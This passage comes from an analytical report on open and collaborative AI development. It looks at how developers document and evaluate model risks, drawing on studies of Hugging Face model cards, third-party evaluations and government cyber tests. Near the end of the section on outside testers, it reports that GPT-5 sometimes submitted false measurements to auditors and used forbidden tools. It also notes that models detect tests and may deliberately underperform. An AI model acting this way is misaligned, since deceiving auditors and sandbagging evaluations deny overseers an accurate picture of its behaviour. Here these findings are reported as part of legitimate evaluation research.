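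Team size is the number of members on the account's Hugging Face profile. If three employees of a large company build a model, its team size includes everyone on the company's account. The measure also doesn't distinguish between an account whose members come from ten universities and one with the same number of members from a single firm. Because individuals own most accounts, the association may partly reflect the difference between individuals and organisations of any size.

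Pull requests come closer to measuring outside help, but they record only what people propose through the model's page. A count of them would miss BigScience's working groups and GitHub discussions, for example. A pull request may also just correct a typo or add a file in another format, and there is little reason to expect such changes to improve the account of the model's biases.

The study also counted commits, which are saved changes to a model's files. Risk documentation was more common among models with more commits in both samples. One person can make many commits, though, so the count measures activity and not necessarily collaboration. *The AI Community Building the Future?* (Osborne, Ding and Kirk, 2024) uses commits to measure collaboration more directly, linking two developers whenever both had saved changes to the same model. Researchers could combine these links with data on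 the developers' employers to identify models that people from several organisations had worked on together, then compare the risk sections of those models with the rest.

The regressions also treat every model as a separate case, although one account may publish dozens of models with the same card, so the results may look more certain than they are. The recorded factors explain only a small part of why some models have risk documentation and others do not. Much of the rest probably depends on who built the model and what they cared about.

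### Leaderboard incentives

From May 2023 to June 2024, Hugging Face ran the first edition of its Open LLM Leaderboard, which ranked language models by their average score on six tests. The tests covered school science, common sense, general knowledge, mathematics and the tendency to repeat popular falsehoods, but not racial or gender bias. Developers of high-ranking models gained attention from users and investors.

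Chakraborti and colleagues found that more accurate models were less likely to come with risk documentation. A model one standard deviation more accurate had 53 per cent lower odds of having it, which would reduce the sample's average chance of 8.7 per cent to about 4 per cent. This may be surprising, since a team that can build an accurate model should also be better at finding its limits.

The researchers think that competition on a single score draws effort away from other work, and that a good score can make further checks seem unnecessary. This is plausible, but the same regression offers weak evidence against it. Developers who submitted a model many times, which the researchers treat as a possible sign of competitiveness, were if anything more likely to document its risks, though the association did not meet the study's threshold for statistical significance.

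The small sample is a greater concern. If 8.7 per cent of 789 models documented risks, the analysis depends on about 69 model cards, which the researchers used to estimate the effects of 24 factors. Statisticians often recommend at least ten cases for each factor. This analysis has fewer than three, so a handful of unusual developers could change the result considerably. The finding that accurate models have worse risk documentation is worth testing again on a larger set, but it is much less secure than the finding about evaluations.

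The same caution applies to the low figure for companies. Companies on the leaderboard had about 80 per cent lower odds of documenting risks than otherwise similar developers, but the larger sample showed no clear difference. Chakraborti and colleagues note in their preprint that companies, universities and non-profits all documented risks more often than the site-wide average.

The proposed remedies would give developers more reason to document their models well. Chakraborti and colleagues suggest that leaderboards show several measures instead of one, and Chae and colleagues suggest safety badges and more prominent listings for models with good documentation. A badge for completing the risk section would be easy to award automatically, but developers could then earn it with a paragraph of generic warnings, so someone would have to read the section before awarding the badge.

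### The most popular models

Some of the models with missing documentation are hobby projects that nobody uses, so their lack of a risk section matters little. For comparison, Chae and colleagues analysed the 500 models with the most downloads on 11 January 2026. Of these, 498 had a model card, 425 stated a licence, 376 had information specifically about safety and 106 had an acceptable-use policy.

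These figures are far higher than 2.2 per cent, partly because of how they were measured, though popular models probably do have better documentation. Chae and colleagues searched the cards for keywords from a US government guide to AI risks, some of which are very common. Any word beginning with "capabilit" counted as a mention of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers. A card that praised a model's "reasoning capabilities" would therefore count, which helps to explain why 256 of the 500 cards appeared to mention these dangers.

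The cards themselves gave a less favourable picture. Their safety sections often warned that a model "may generate harmful content" without describing any tests, observed failures or conditions under which its safeguards stopped working. Users deciding whether a model is suitable for a school or clinic learn almost nothing from such a warning.

The wording of the cards depended mainly on who had written them. When Chae and colleagues grouped the cards by the similarity of their text, models from the same developer tended to land in the same group. Cards from Meta and Google contained many of the keywords, while those for Alibaba's Qwen models contained few. The number of downloads explained less than 1 per cent of the variation. This supports the priority view, since all 500 models were popular and nearly all had a card, but what the cards said still depended on each developer's habits. The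 sample contained no unpopular models, so the result does not show that popularity is irrelevant in general.

*AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) describes a similar imbalance in a varied sample of 100 Hugging Face model cards. More than 90 per cent covered the model's design, computing needs and test results. About 60 per cent listed uses to avoid, and only about 20 per cent discussed how to interpret the model's behaviour.

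*A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness in Hugging Face* (Erfan, Ryan and Rahman, 2026) is a larger and more recent study that looked beyond the best-known models to the 97,940 with more than 100 downloads. It used an automated tool to turn each model's page into a bill of materials, a machine-readable list of what went into the model. The tool found a licence for 73 per cent of the models and a training dataset for 39 per cent. On average, it could fill in only 19.5 per cent of the model card section, which includes limitations, safety risks and ethical considerations.

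That figure partly reflects how the tool scores cards. No model scored above 50 per cent on the section, and it is hard to believe that none of almost 98,000 models had a reasonably complete card. The tool may have missed information written in ordinary prose, or checked for items that hardly any developer provides. The score therefore reflects what software can extract from the cards more than what a careful reader would learn from them.

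The studies report very different rates because they examined different models and counted different things:

| Study | Models | What counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chakraborti and colleagues | 456,545 usable models, June 2024 | A risk heading | 21.6% |
| Chakraborti and colleagues | The same models | Risk text other than stock phrases | 2.2% |
| Rao and colleagues | 461,181 model cards, July 2024 | Risk text with real content | 2.1% |
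| Rao and colleagues | The same cards | Distinct risk text | 0.6% |
| Chakraborti and colleagues | 7,092 models with public training data | Risk text other than stock phrases | 7.9% |
| Chae and colleagues | 500 most-downloaded models, January 2026 | Safety-specific information | 75.2% |

### How developers decide what to document

The interviews by Tang and colleagues help explain why risk sections are so often empty. The researchers interviewed 17 developers, all in the United States or Europe, and examined documentation from nine of them. The developers had volunteered for a study about documentation, so they were probably more interested in it than most, but many had still left out risks they knew about.

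Several developers chose what to report based on how easy it was to measure. One used FairFace, a standard set of photographs, to test for bias in a model that handles images, because FairFace was simple to run and other teams had used it. The same developer did not test how often the model made things up because they had rarely seen companies report that. Another developer considered toxicity too dependent on culture to measure and preferred to report reliability, for which good methods already existed. Tang and colleagues point out that researchers do have ways to measure toxicity across cultures. The developers were therefore responding to how hard the work seemed, and better tools or clearer instructions might make it seem easier.

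Readers' lack of interest also discouraged developers. One who had written at length about a model's ethical problems never received a comment on that section. Another said that people approved of such sections but did not find them necessary. Users often skipped the card and asked questions on the chat service Discord instead. This weakens the argument that openness creates accountability, because scrutiny can improve a document only if somebody reads it and responds.

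Commercial and legal concerns gave developers reasons to withhold information. One asked, "Why would anyone want to share their weaknesses?" A developer at a start-up that sells efficient models thought bias and false statements could be measured, but the company had decided to work on efficiency first. Others withheld details of their training data because the data included copyrighted material or the details might help a competitor. One worried that describing the proper uses of a model could make its creator liable when someone misused it, and wanted a licence that disclaimed all responsibility. Although these developers had released their models openly, they had many of the same reasons for secrecy as a closed company.

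The best risk sections came from teams with specialist help. At one company, an ethics team tried to get the model to produce offensive text and helped write up the results. A developer there said the risk section was the only one "not written by developers". An academic group without such specialists tested its model informally. The group could tell that the model sometimes made things up but not how often, so its model card could give only a general warning.

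Larger teams document risks more often, possibly because a big organisation is more likely to employ someone who knows how to test for bias and has time to do it. If so, the number of organisations involved matters less than whether any of them provides such a person. BigScience recruited specialists as volunteers, though a single company can hire them.

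## Who evaluates the risks of open models

Under the collaboration view, outsiders should add to the tests that developers of open models run, while under the diffusion view, developers and outsiders should each leave the testing to the other. The evidence partly supports both views. Outsiders test a few famous open models heavily and most others hardly at all, and developers of open models report on their own tests about as unevenly as other developers do.

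### How to score an evaluation

*Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh et al., 2025) studied 186 reports that developers published when they released a model, and 183 sources published after release, such as research papers and leaderboards. Outsiders wrote 152 of the later sources. Developers wrote the other 31, and in 18 of those they tested competitors' models alongside their own.

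The researchers looked for evaluations of seven social impacts: bias, sensitive content such as hate speech, unequal performance across groups or languages, environmental cost, privacy, financial cost, and the labour of people who label data or moderate content. They scored each one from 0 to 3 for detail. For bias, the scale works like this:

| Score | What earns it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | No evaluation | The model card never mentions bias |
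| 1 | A vague mention | The card says that the developer checks for bias |
| 2 | A concrete result with little about the method | The card gives the model's percentage on a named bias test |
| 3 | Enough detail to understand or repeat the test | The card also describes the test questions, the scoring and the limits of the result |

A developer could also earn a 1 for environmental and financial cost by giving technical details, such as chip type and training time, that would let others estimate the cost.

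A high score means a reader can tell what the testers did, not that the test was good. BLOOM's bias test, for example, could score high even though its result was hard to interpret. One researcher scored each report and others made spot checks, but nobody formally measured how often they agreed, so small differences between developers mean little. Several of the authors work at Hugging Face or EleutherAI, which the study also scores. They do not seem to have favoured their employers, which averaged 0.43 and 0.61.

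### Developers say less than outsiders

In the study by Reuel and colleagues, developers' evaluations averaged 0.72 and third parties' averaged 2.62, but the two averages measure different things. Each developer's release report received seven scores, one for each type of impact, with a 0 for any it left out. An outside paper on bias was scored only on bias, so it received no zeros for leaving out privacy or electricity. Reuel and colleagues also found most of the outside papers by searching for these seven subjects, and kept the peer-reviewed ones. The 2.62 therefore describes how thorough outsiders are once they have decided to test something, not how thoroughly they test the typical model.

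The developers' average is still low, and it is lower, at about 0.55, for release reports alone, which are what people can read when they choose a model. Developers raised the overall average with evaluations they published later, sometimes much later. OpenAI's fairness results for GPT-3.5, for instance, appeared a year and a half after the model.

Outsiders also cannot supply all the information that developers omit. Only 12 per cent of developers' reports mentioned data and moderation labour, and the researchers found no outside evaluations of it for any model. A university team can download a model and measure how often it produces slurs, but it cannot find out how many people the developer hired to label them or what it paid. Outside evaluations of financial cost never scored above 1. This limits the argument that openness makes up for thin documentation.

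### Do open and collaborative developers report more?

These are the developers' own average scores, across all their releases in the study:

| Developer | Releases | Open or closed | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | 8 | Mostly open-weight | 1.18 |
| Google | 15 | About half open-weight | 1.17 |
| BigScience | 3 | Fully open, multi-party | 0.86 |
| OpenAI | 17 | Mostly closed | 0.74 |
| EleutherAI | 4 | Fully open | 0.61 |
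| Ai2 | 6 | Fully open | 0.60 |
| Anthropic | 9 | Closed | 0.51 |

BigScience reported more than OpenAI and Anthropic but less than Meta and Google. Its best score was 2.33, on unequal performance, which was the highest among the 16 developers in the paper's main comparison. The project was built around 46 languages, so one would hope for a high score here.

Its environmental score was only 1.0, despite BLOOM's careful carbon estimate. The score is an average over three releases, so one 3 and two 0s would produce it. These averages reflect how consistently a developer documents its models more than the quality of its best document.

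The study includes three other joint projects, with one release each. EuroLLM, from a consortium of groups in several European countries, scored 0.71. A model from BAAI and TeleAI, two Chinese research institutes, scored 0.57, and one from the Shanghai AI Laboratory and two universities scored 0.29. With BigScience, there are six releases from four projects, whose averages range from 0.29 to 0.86. These results are too few and too varied to suggest that sharing the work reliably leads to better reporting.

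The averages by type of organisation are also inconclusive. Academic developers averaged 0.77, non-profits 0.56, companies 0.55 and government-affiliated developers 0.36. The academic figure covers eight releases, three of them from BigScience. Non-profits averaged about the same as companies, even though two of them, EleutherAI and Ai2, release far more of their materials. One of the study's interviewees thought non-profits evaluate less because they have less money.

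In another rough comparison, covering all 186 releases, developers that released only open models averaged 0.48, those that released only closed models averaged 0.31, and those that released both averaged 0.70. The last group includes Google, Meta and OpenAI, so the size of a developer's staff may matter more than its release policy.

### Openness and the reporting of costs

A regression in the study's appendix estimates how openness relates to the detail of evaluations, controlling for year, type of organisation, country and developer. It counts a model as open if its weights are available. The association was clear for two of the seven impacts, environmental cost (a coefficient of 0.71) and financial cost (0.77). For these two, evaluations of open models had roughly twice the odds of a higher score (e^0.71 ≈ 2.0 and e^0.77 ≈ 2.2). The range for environmental cost is wide, from almost no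 difference to about four times the odds.

The estimates for the other five impacts are compatible with no difference. The estimate for sensitive content leans slightly towards closed models, possibly because companies with popular chatbots worry about embarrassing output.

Reuel and colleagues combined developers' and outsiders' reports in this regression, so the result does not isolate what open developers do. Outsiders who can run a model themselves can measure its electricity use, and this could produce part of the association even if the developer makes no extra effort.

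Google offers a cleaner comparison because it releases both the open-weight Gemma models and the closed Gemini models. Across the four releases of each that the paper scores, Gemma averages 1.14 and Gemini 0.89. The whole gap comes from environmental and financial cost, on which all four Gemini reports scored 0. On the other five impacts, Gemma averages 1.20 and Gemini 1.25.

Both families come from Google, so the company's general attitude to transparency cannot explain this gap. Openness might, but Gemma models are also much smaller, and Google may be more willing to discuss what they cost because competitors would learn less from it. Neither family consistently scored higher on the other impacts. They tied on bias, Gemma scored higher on sensitive content (1.75 against 1.5) and privacy (2.0 against 1.5), and Gemini scored higher on unequal performance and labour.

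### Reporting has declined

Release reports from 2022 averaged 0.73. The average fell to 0.58 in 2023, 0.55 in 2024 and 0.42 in the first three quarters of 2025. Environmental reporting fell furthest, from 1.59 in 2022 to 0.23 in 2025. The average recovered somewhat in the third quarter of 2025, to 0.66 for the 11 releases.

New companies account for some of the decline. The study covers 17 releases from 2022 and 74 from 2024, and several of the newer developers reported nothing at all. But established developers also reported less. Meta's reports on its OPT, Llama 1 and Llama 2 models scored 3 for both bias and sensitive content, while its report on Llama 4 scored 1 for each. Meta's score in the transparency index also fell while its models' weights stayed open.

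The decline also makes it misleading to compare BigScience's 0.86 with the scores of 2025 models, because BLOOM came out in 2022, when reports were generally better. BigScience scored only slightly above that year's average, and Meta's OPT, a model of the same size from the same year, scored 1.43.

Reuel and colleagues interviewed ten people who develop or evaluate models to find out why reporting had fallen. One, who worked at a company, said of bias, "it's something we downplay", and blamed the political climate. Another said that companies leave out environmental figures to avoid looking bad. Someone at a non-profit said that organisations that rent computing power may be unable to calculate their emissions because the provider will not reveal where its data centre is. The researchers found these people through their own contacts, so the interviews suggest explanations but cannot show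 how common each one is.

### What outsiders test

Third-party evaluations of open and closed models were about equally detailed, averaging 2.06 and 2.08 across the seven impacts. The number of evaluations differed much more:

| Impact | Evaluations of open models | Evaluations of closed models |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitive content | 704 | 488 |
| Bias | 196 | 164 |
| Unequal performance | 149 | 141 |
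| Environmental cost | 123 | 9 |
| Financial cost | 93 | 67 |
| Privacy | 89 | 47 |
| Data and moderation labour | 0 | 0 |
| **Total** | **1,354** | **916** |

Open models have more evaluations in total, but the study includes 132 open releases and only 54 closed ones. Although open models are easy to test, they had fewer evaluations per release, about 10 compared with about 17 for closed models.

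The exception is environmental impact, which outsiders evaluated more than five times as often for open models as for closed ones, even after allowing for the number of releases. Researchers can measure a model's energy use when they run it on their own machines, but not when they send questions to a company's servers. The difference is good evidence that openness leads to more evaluation where a test requires the weights. Tests for bias or hate speech need only the model's answers, which a closed model can also provide.

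Some problems are visible only in the training data. In 2022 the German non-profit LAION released LAION-5B, a list of almost six billion links to captioned images, which developers used to train image generators such as Stable Diffusion. David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory searched it for child sexual abuse material. Thiel narrowed the search using LAION's own estimates of which images were unsafe, then compared those images' digital fingerprints with those of known illegal images. Thiel's December 2023 paper, *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models*, reported more than 3,000 suspected cases, about 1,000 of which other organisations had confirmed.

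LAION withdrew the dataset. In August 2024 it released a cleaned version, Re-LAION-5B, after using lists of known material from child-protection organisations to remove 2,236 links. This is close to what advocates of openness promise, because an outsider found a serious fault that the developer had missed and other organisations helped to fix it. Nobody outside a company could have done the same with a private dataset, which might contain similar material without anyone knowing.

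The LAION case is a less encouraging example of how quickly openness exposes problems. The dataset was one of the best-known image datasets in the world, yet it had been public for about 21 months when Thiel reported the problem. LAION could not retrieve the copies that people had already downloaded or change the models they had trained. A public list of links can also help other people find illegal images as easily as it helps researchers. The discovery depended on open data, and downloadable weights alone would not have been enough to make it.

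### Popularity directs scrutiny

Outsiders mostly test models that many people have heard of. OpenAI and Meta together account for 42 per cent of the 2,270 third-party evaluations in the study:

| Developer | Releases | Third-party evaluations | Evaluations per release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | 8 | 430 | 54 |
| OpenAI | 17 | 518 | 30 |
| Anthropic | 9 | 179 | 20 |
| Google | 15 | 216 | 14 |
| BigScience | 3 | 21 | 7 |
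| EleutherAI | 4 | 23 | 6 |
| Ai2 | 6 | 11 | 2 |

A completely open project can still receive little evaluation. Ai2 releases far more material than Meta, yet Meta's models received about 30 times as many evaluations per release. Ai2's 11 evaluations covered only sensitive content and environmental impact. The researchers found no outside evaluations of bias, unequal performance or privacy in Ai2's models, although these models are among the easiest to study.

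The method probably exaggerates this pattern. The researchers searched only for papers from 2024 onwards, so they missed earlier work on BLOOM, including Stanford's HELM tests. They also chose developers partly for their visibility. The table counts only evaluations of social impacts, which leaves out the many other studies of EleutherAI's Pythia models. Even so, these choices seem unlikely to explain a gap as large as the one between Meta and Ai2.

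Small collaborative projects get little of the outside scrutiny that their openness is supposed to attract, because testers reasonably start with the models that most people use, where a flaw can do the most harm. The problem is worst for models in less widely spoken languages. Reuel and colleagues found that these receive far less attention, and an interviewee pointed out that some regions also have fewer tests to use. The developers of such a model may be the only people with both the language skills and the motivation to test it.

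Government testers also concentrate on leading models. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) assessed DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and estimated that its capabilities were about eight months behind the frontier. According to NIST, the standards agency that houses CAISI, the center also assessed GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.ai released in June. DeepSeek and Z.ai are both single companies that release weights.

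### Dangerous capabilities

None of the social-impact scores covers a model's ability to help someone make a biological weapon or break into a computer network. Reuel and colleagues read some reports on these subjects by specialist testers but left them out of their figures. Work on these dangers earned no points, so Anthropic's score of 0.51 is a poor measure of how much it tests its models. By contrast, the 2026 edition of the *International AI Safety Report* is limited to risks at the frontier of AI capabilities and omits the bias, privacy, copyright and environmental issues that the previous edition covered.

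The Foundation Model Transparency Index gives points for disclosing risks of any kind. In the 2025 edition, Wan and colleagues used five risk indicators, each worth 20 per cent of the risk score. They asked whether a company:

- lists the risks that it considered during development;
- tests for risks before release and publishes the results at release;
- publishes the code and prompts that others need to repeat those tests;
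- names the outside organisations that tested the model before release;
- names the outside parties that it hired to evaluate risks.

Among the open-weight developers, IBM scored 100 per cent, AI21 Labs 60, DeepSeek and Meta 20 each, and Alibaba 0. Among the closed developers, Anthropic and OpenAI scored 60 each, Amazon and Writer 40 each, Google 20, and Midjourney, Mistral and xAI 0. The open developers averaged 40 per cent and the closed developers 28, but without IBM the open average would be 25. On a related group of indicators about safeguards, the open developers averaged 32 per cent and the closed developers 40.

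Only four of the 13 companies tested their models for risks before release and published the results when the model came out. Of these, AI21 Labs and IBM had open models, and Anthropic and OpenAI had closed ones. Twelve companies published tests of what their models could do. Alibaba, DeepSeek and Meta were not among the four that published risk results, so people who download their models generally have to look elsewhere for evidence about risks.

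Fully open projects have more often reported whether a model refuses harmful requests than whether it could carry them out. For example, Ai2's safety tests for the models it released in 2024 mainly checked whether a model refused dangerous questions, including disguised ones, without refusing harmless ones. Such tests are useful for a chatbot but less informative about open weights, because users can train the refusals away and then draw on whatever knowledge the model has.

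In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues from EleutherAI and the UK AI Security Institute filtered text about biological threats out of the training data and trained models of about seven billion weights on the rest. The filtered models resisted later attempts to teach them the missing material, through up to 10,000 steps of training on 300 million tokens of text about biological threats. They could still use dangerous information if someone put it in the prompt. The two organisations were studying a risk specific to open weights, using a method available only to a model's developer because it changes the data before the model is trained.

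Small projects have a reasonable case for doing less risk evaluation. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) proposes judging an open release by its marginal risk, the danger it adds beyond what existing tools and models already make possible. It recommends the most intensive testing for open models that surpass the best closed ones and simplified tests for those well below the frontier. Most fully open models are in the lower group. However, the framework also notes that most evaluations do not systematically compare open models with existing tools or closed models. Developers need that comparison to support a claim that a release adds little risk.

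Before OpenAI released its open-weight gpt-oss models in August 2025, it trained the larger one for dangerous abilities to find out what a malicious user could achieve. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) reports that this model came within 1.2 percentage points of OpenAI's leading closed model on a test of practical knowledge about biological risks. Open-weight models from the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Moonshot AI performed comparably. OpenAI released the gpt-oss models after concluding that doing so could add new biological capabilities.

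Few outsiders had enough computing power to repeat this experiment. OpenAI asked outside reviewers to assess its methods instead. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), the review took several weeks and changed how the company trained the model for the final tests. OpenAI published the recommendations it accepted and its reasons for rejecting others. One of the more thorough examinations of an open-weight model came from a mostly closed developer with a large budget, although volunteers could in principle have organised a similar review.

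### A government test of Kimi K3

Moonshot AI released its Kimi K3 model on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. While the weights were still due for release, the British and American government testing bodies, UK AISI and CAISI, described their joint evaluation of the model's hacking abilities in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). This third-party test of an open-weight model therefore did not rely on public weights.

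TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* reports later results from the same agencies. The agencies gave Kimi K3 access to a simulated company network and measured how far it got through an attack ending in data theft. It reached step 17 on average. GLM-5.2, which the agencies had considered the open-weight model most capable of cyberattacks, reached step 11, and the leading US models averaged 28.5. Later steps take longer and need more specialist knowledge, so the step counts understate how far Kimi K3 was behind the US models.

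The agencies concluded that Kimi K3 could attack small, poorly defended company networks on its own if someone gave it a target and a way in. Four closed models had already completed the simulated attack, so this ability was not new. But because Kimi K3's weights are open, people can use this ability without a company monitoring them. The agencies tested open and closed models on the same task, so readers can judge Kimi K3's marginal risk, which they could not have done from the developer's own results. But governments have enough staff to test only a few models this way, and they have good reason to choose the most capable ones.

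### Outside testers without open weights

Closed developers can also bring other organisations into their safety work. OpenAI has used outside testers since GPT-4. Some organisations run their own tests, others review the company's methods, and individual experts try the model on tasks from their field. Before GPT-5's release, for instance, biologists judged how much it would help a novice compared with someone like themselves.

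These testers sometimes get access that the public never gets. For GPT-5, OpenAI gave outside groups early versions of the model, including some without the usual safeguards. It also let some of them read the model's private reasoning, where they could look for signs that it was deliberately underperforming on a test. Bengio and colleagues report that models have become better at telling tests from real use, so this check is increasingly important.

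A multi-party evaluation of a closed model can find serious faults and make them public. The testing organisation Apollo Research reported in *Apollo's GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI's system card)* that GPT-5 sometimes submitted false measurements to auditors and broke explicit promises not to use forbidden tools, though it deceived less often than OpenAI's earlier o3 model.

However, the testers sign confidentiality agreements, and OpenAI must approve what they publish. OpenAI says that it checks for accuracy and confidential information, and that it never makes payment depend on the result. In contract extracts that OpenAI has released, its confidential information includes testers' own findings about models that are not yet public. Readers can see the reports that OpenAI approved, but cannot tell whether there were others. Someone who downloads an open model can publish any findings at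 any time, and does not need to stay on good terms with the developer to test the next one.

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) argue in *Frontier AI Auditing* that current third-party assessments are inadequate. Most rely on public information, which seldom shows whether a company softened or withheld bad results. When developers grant deeper access, they can influence the timing, scope and publication of the work. Brundage and colleagues want independent auditors to see confidential records, interview staff and examine how a company makes safety decisions, much as financial auditors inspect a company's accounts.

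Their proposal is for frontier AI companies, but the reasoning also applies to open projects. Published weights do not show who raised a concern before release or why the team went ahead anyway. If a project keeps its discussions public, as BigScience did, outsiders who read them can learn some of this without an auditor.

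## How to check a claim of improvement

Suppose eight universities build a language model together and release its weights, training data and code. They say their open programme improved documentation and risk analysis, and they offer two pieces of evidence. The new model's card fills all ten sections of a standard template, while the card for an earlier model built by one of the universities alone filled six. The new model also refuses 92 per cent of the harmful requests in a safety test, up from 85 per cent for the earlier model.

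The universities are imaginary, but their evidence resembles what real developers publish. A reader can check it by asking whether the document has substance, whether outsiders can reproduce the results, what the universities are comparing themselves with, who did the scoring, and whether openness caused the change. It makes sense to ask in that order because the early checks take little work, and if the risk section is empty, there is no need to ask whether openness improved it.

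### Does the document have substance?

Finding the document can take longer than expected. The AI Accountability Lab, which grades the training-data summaries that EU law requires, reported in August 2026 that its researchers had found some companies' summaries only by accident. OpenAI had put its summary on a general help page about the AI Act, separate from its model documentation. Even a good summary is of little use to people who never see it, so it helps to check whether the model's main page links to it.

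The next step is to read the four new sections. Suppose one lists unsuitable uses, and another describes a bias test with its method and results. Training software produced the third, on carbon emissions. The fourth, on risks, contains only a warning that the model may generate harmful content. The card has then gained only two sections that took some thought, the ones on unsuitable uses and bias.

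A useful test of a sentence in a model card is whether it would be just as true of almost any other model. The warning about harmful content fails this test. So does an answer in Microsoft's document about the data behind its Phi-4 model. Blankvoort and colleagues found that Microsoft answered a question about whether it had used public data by writing that it "follows all relevant laws and regulations pertaining to personal information". Someone counting completed answers would include this one, although it does not answer the question.

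### Machine-written model cards

Counting filled sections is a rough way to measure documentation, and it has become less reliable because software now fills in some of them. In *What's documented in AI?*, Liang, Rajani and colleagues (2024) examined 32,111 model cards from October 2022 and found a section on environmental impact in 639. In 542 of those (84.8 per cent), the text matched a template from AutoNLP or AutoTrain, tools that train a model and write part of its card.

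Environmental sections were becoming more common at the time, while most other sections were becoming rarer. Most developers who included one had used a tool that estimates emissions. The estimates were useful to readers, but the growing number of these sections was poor evidence that developers were making more effort or giving the climate higher priority.

Automatically generated text had become much more common in model cards by 2025. For *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025) collected data on 1.86 million Hugging Face models and traced which ones developers had adapted from others. About 30 per cent of the adapted models had cards containing the words "automatically generated" or "generated automatically". The true share with automatic text is probably higher, because developers can delete the phrase and chatbot-written text may not include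 it.

Language models can now write the whole card. In *MetaGAI* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026), ten language models wrote cards from research papers, and other language models graded the results. The number of fields a model filled in was a poor guide to the quality of its text. Google's Gemma-3-27B filled in 73 per cent of the fields that a complete card would have had, and its text averaged 3.94 out of 5 for quality. GPT-5-Mini filled in only 22 per cent, but its text averaged 4.28. One model, from Alibaba's Qwen family, came top on both measures.

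The models did best on factual fields, such as a model's size and design, and worst on abstract ones, such as ethical considerations, on which the papers contained little information. A program can summarise an existing bias test, but if nobody has run one, it can only leave the section blank or fill it with generalities.

In *Automatic Model Card Generation Using an LLM*, Toma, Grewal and Bezemer (2026) tried a similar tool on 48 popular models. Just over half of the generated cards were entirely correct, and the rest typically had one inaccurate section. The text differed most from the human-written cards in sections that need judgement, such as caveats and recommendations. Newer language models probably make fewer mistakes, but better writing makes the counting problem worse, because fluent generic warnings are harder to tell from real analysis.

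The eight universities could deal with this by stating which sections a person wrote or checked. Readers can also ignore the section count and look for statements specific enough to be proved wrong, such as a named test, its result and the conditions under which the model failed.

### What can an outsider reproduce?

The universities' second piece of evidence is a number, so an outsider can try to obtain the same number by following the same method. What this requires depends on what the universities release. Michaelov and colleagues set out which scientific conclusions each level of access can support, and their framework applies to the safety test as follows:

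| What outsiders have | What they can check | What they still cannot tell |
|---|---|---|
| An interface only | Whether the model ever gives a harmful answer, and roughly how often the product refuses today | Whether it is the same version that the universities tested, and whether the model or a separate filter refused |
| The weights, with code to run them | How often a fixed version of the model refuses, and how it compares with other open-weight models | Whether the test questions were in the training data, and often why the rate changed |
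| The weights, training data and training code | Whether the test questions were in the training data, and which data or training step changed the result | Whether the test measures the right thing |

An interface is enough to produce what Michaelov and colleagues call an existence proof, such as a single harmful answer. But a refusal rate describes how a model usually behaves, and outsiders can check it through an interface only if the provider keeps that exact version available. Providers often retire old models. The two GPT-3.5 versions whose results on prime numbers differed so much are no longer available, so nobody can repeat that comparison.

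Outsiders who have the weights can rerun the test as often as they like, but they may get slightly different results because hardware, software versions and methods of compressing a model all affect its output. The score also depends on how answers are marked. Someone has to decide whether a vague or partial answer counts as a refusal, and Michaelov and colleagues warn that automatic marking is unreliable. The universities should therefore publish the questions, settings and marking code along with the score.

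They should also publish the number of questions. If the test had only 100, two models that were equally likely to refuse would still differ by seven points or more roughly one time in eight, assuming their answers were independent. With 1,000 questions, they would almost never differ by that much.

Access to a model's weights also lets researchers run tests that they can't run through a chat window. For example, to test whether a model has learned grammar, they can compare the probabilities it assigns to a correct sentence and to a nearly identical incorrect one. This works better than asking the model which sentence is correct, because a model that has learned the grammar may still fail to interpret the question. Researchers could try the same approach on BLOOM's ambiguous bias test.

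If the test questions were in the training data, the model may have learned the expected answers to those questions without becoming any safer on others. To rule this out as an explanation for the universities' result, outsiders need access to the data so they can search it for the questions. If they also have the training code, they can retrain the model without certain data, or train it several times from different random starting points to see how much the result varies.

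Retraining a large model costs far more than most research groups can afford, so a result may be reproducible in principle without anyone having reproduced it. Readers can ask for the name of someone outside the programme who has tried. These methods can't check every claim. If the universities write that lawyers reviewed the data before training, outsiders would need meeting records or interviews to confirm it.

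One of the ten researchers who wrote this framework works at EleutherAI, which builds fully open models. But readers don't have to take the argument on trust, because they can check what each kind of access makes possible. Michaelov and colleagues also stress that open materials do not make a badly designed test reliable.

### What is the baseline?

The universities compared their new model with an older one of their own. This can show that their documentation changed, but not how they compare with anyone else. They would need to compare themselves with a similar closed project to support a claim about openness, and with a similar open project from a single organisation to support a claim about working together. The phrase "our open programme" covers both ideas, so they need both comparisons.

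A low baseline, such as the average model on Hugging Face, would make almost any serious project look good. Even a comparison with other popular models could mislead. Laufer and colleagues found that the card for an original model was, on average, about twice as long as the card for a model adapted from it. A consortium that trains a model from scratch should therefore compare its card with those of other models trained from scratch.

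The fairest method is also to compare both model cards as they stood on release day, because developers sometimes add test results months later, which gives an older model an advantage if a researcher compares today's versions. Both cards should be scored on the same questions, with no points for openness itself, since that would make the comparison circular. The questions of the Foundation Model Transparency Index (FMTI) changed between the two dates, so they do not meet this requirement.

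A programme can also choose a measure that suits it. IBM and Writer had the two highest scores in the 2025 transparency index. But the AI Accountability Lab's *GPAI Training Transparency*, an online list, grades EU training-data summaries. In December 2026, it included three recent versions of IBM's Granite language models and two of Writer's Palmyra models among those for which the researchers could find no summary. The lab describes its list of missing summaries as preliminary, and the index scored earlier models. Still, either measure alone would give the wrong impression of both companies. The universities could avoid suspicion by choosing and publishing their measures before training began.

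### Who did the scoring?

In the example, the universities' own staff counted the sections and ran the safety test. They may have done both honestly, but they chose what to count and had a reason to hope for a good result. A better check would have two outsiders score both cards independently, with names and dates removed as far as possible, and report how often they agreed.

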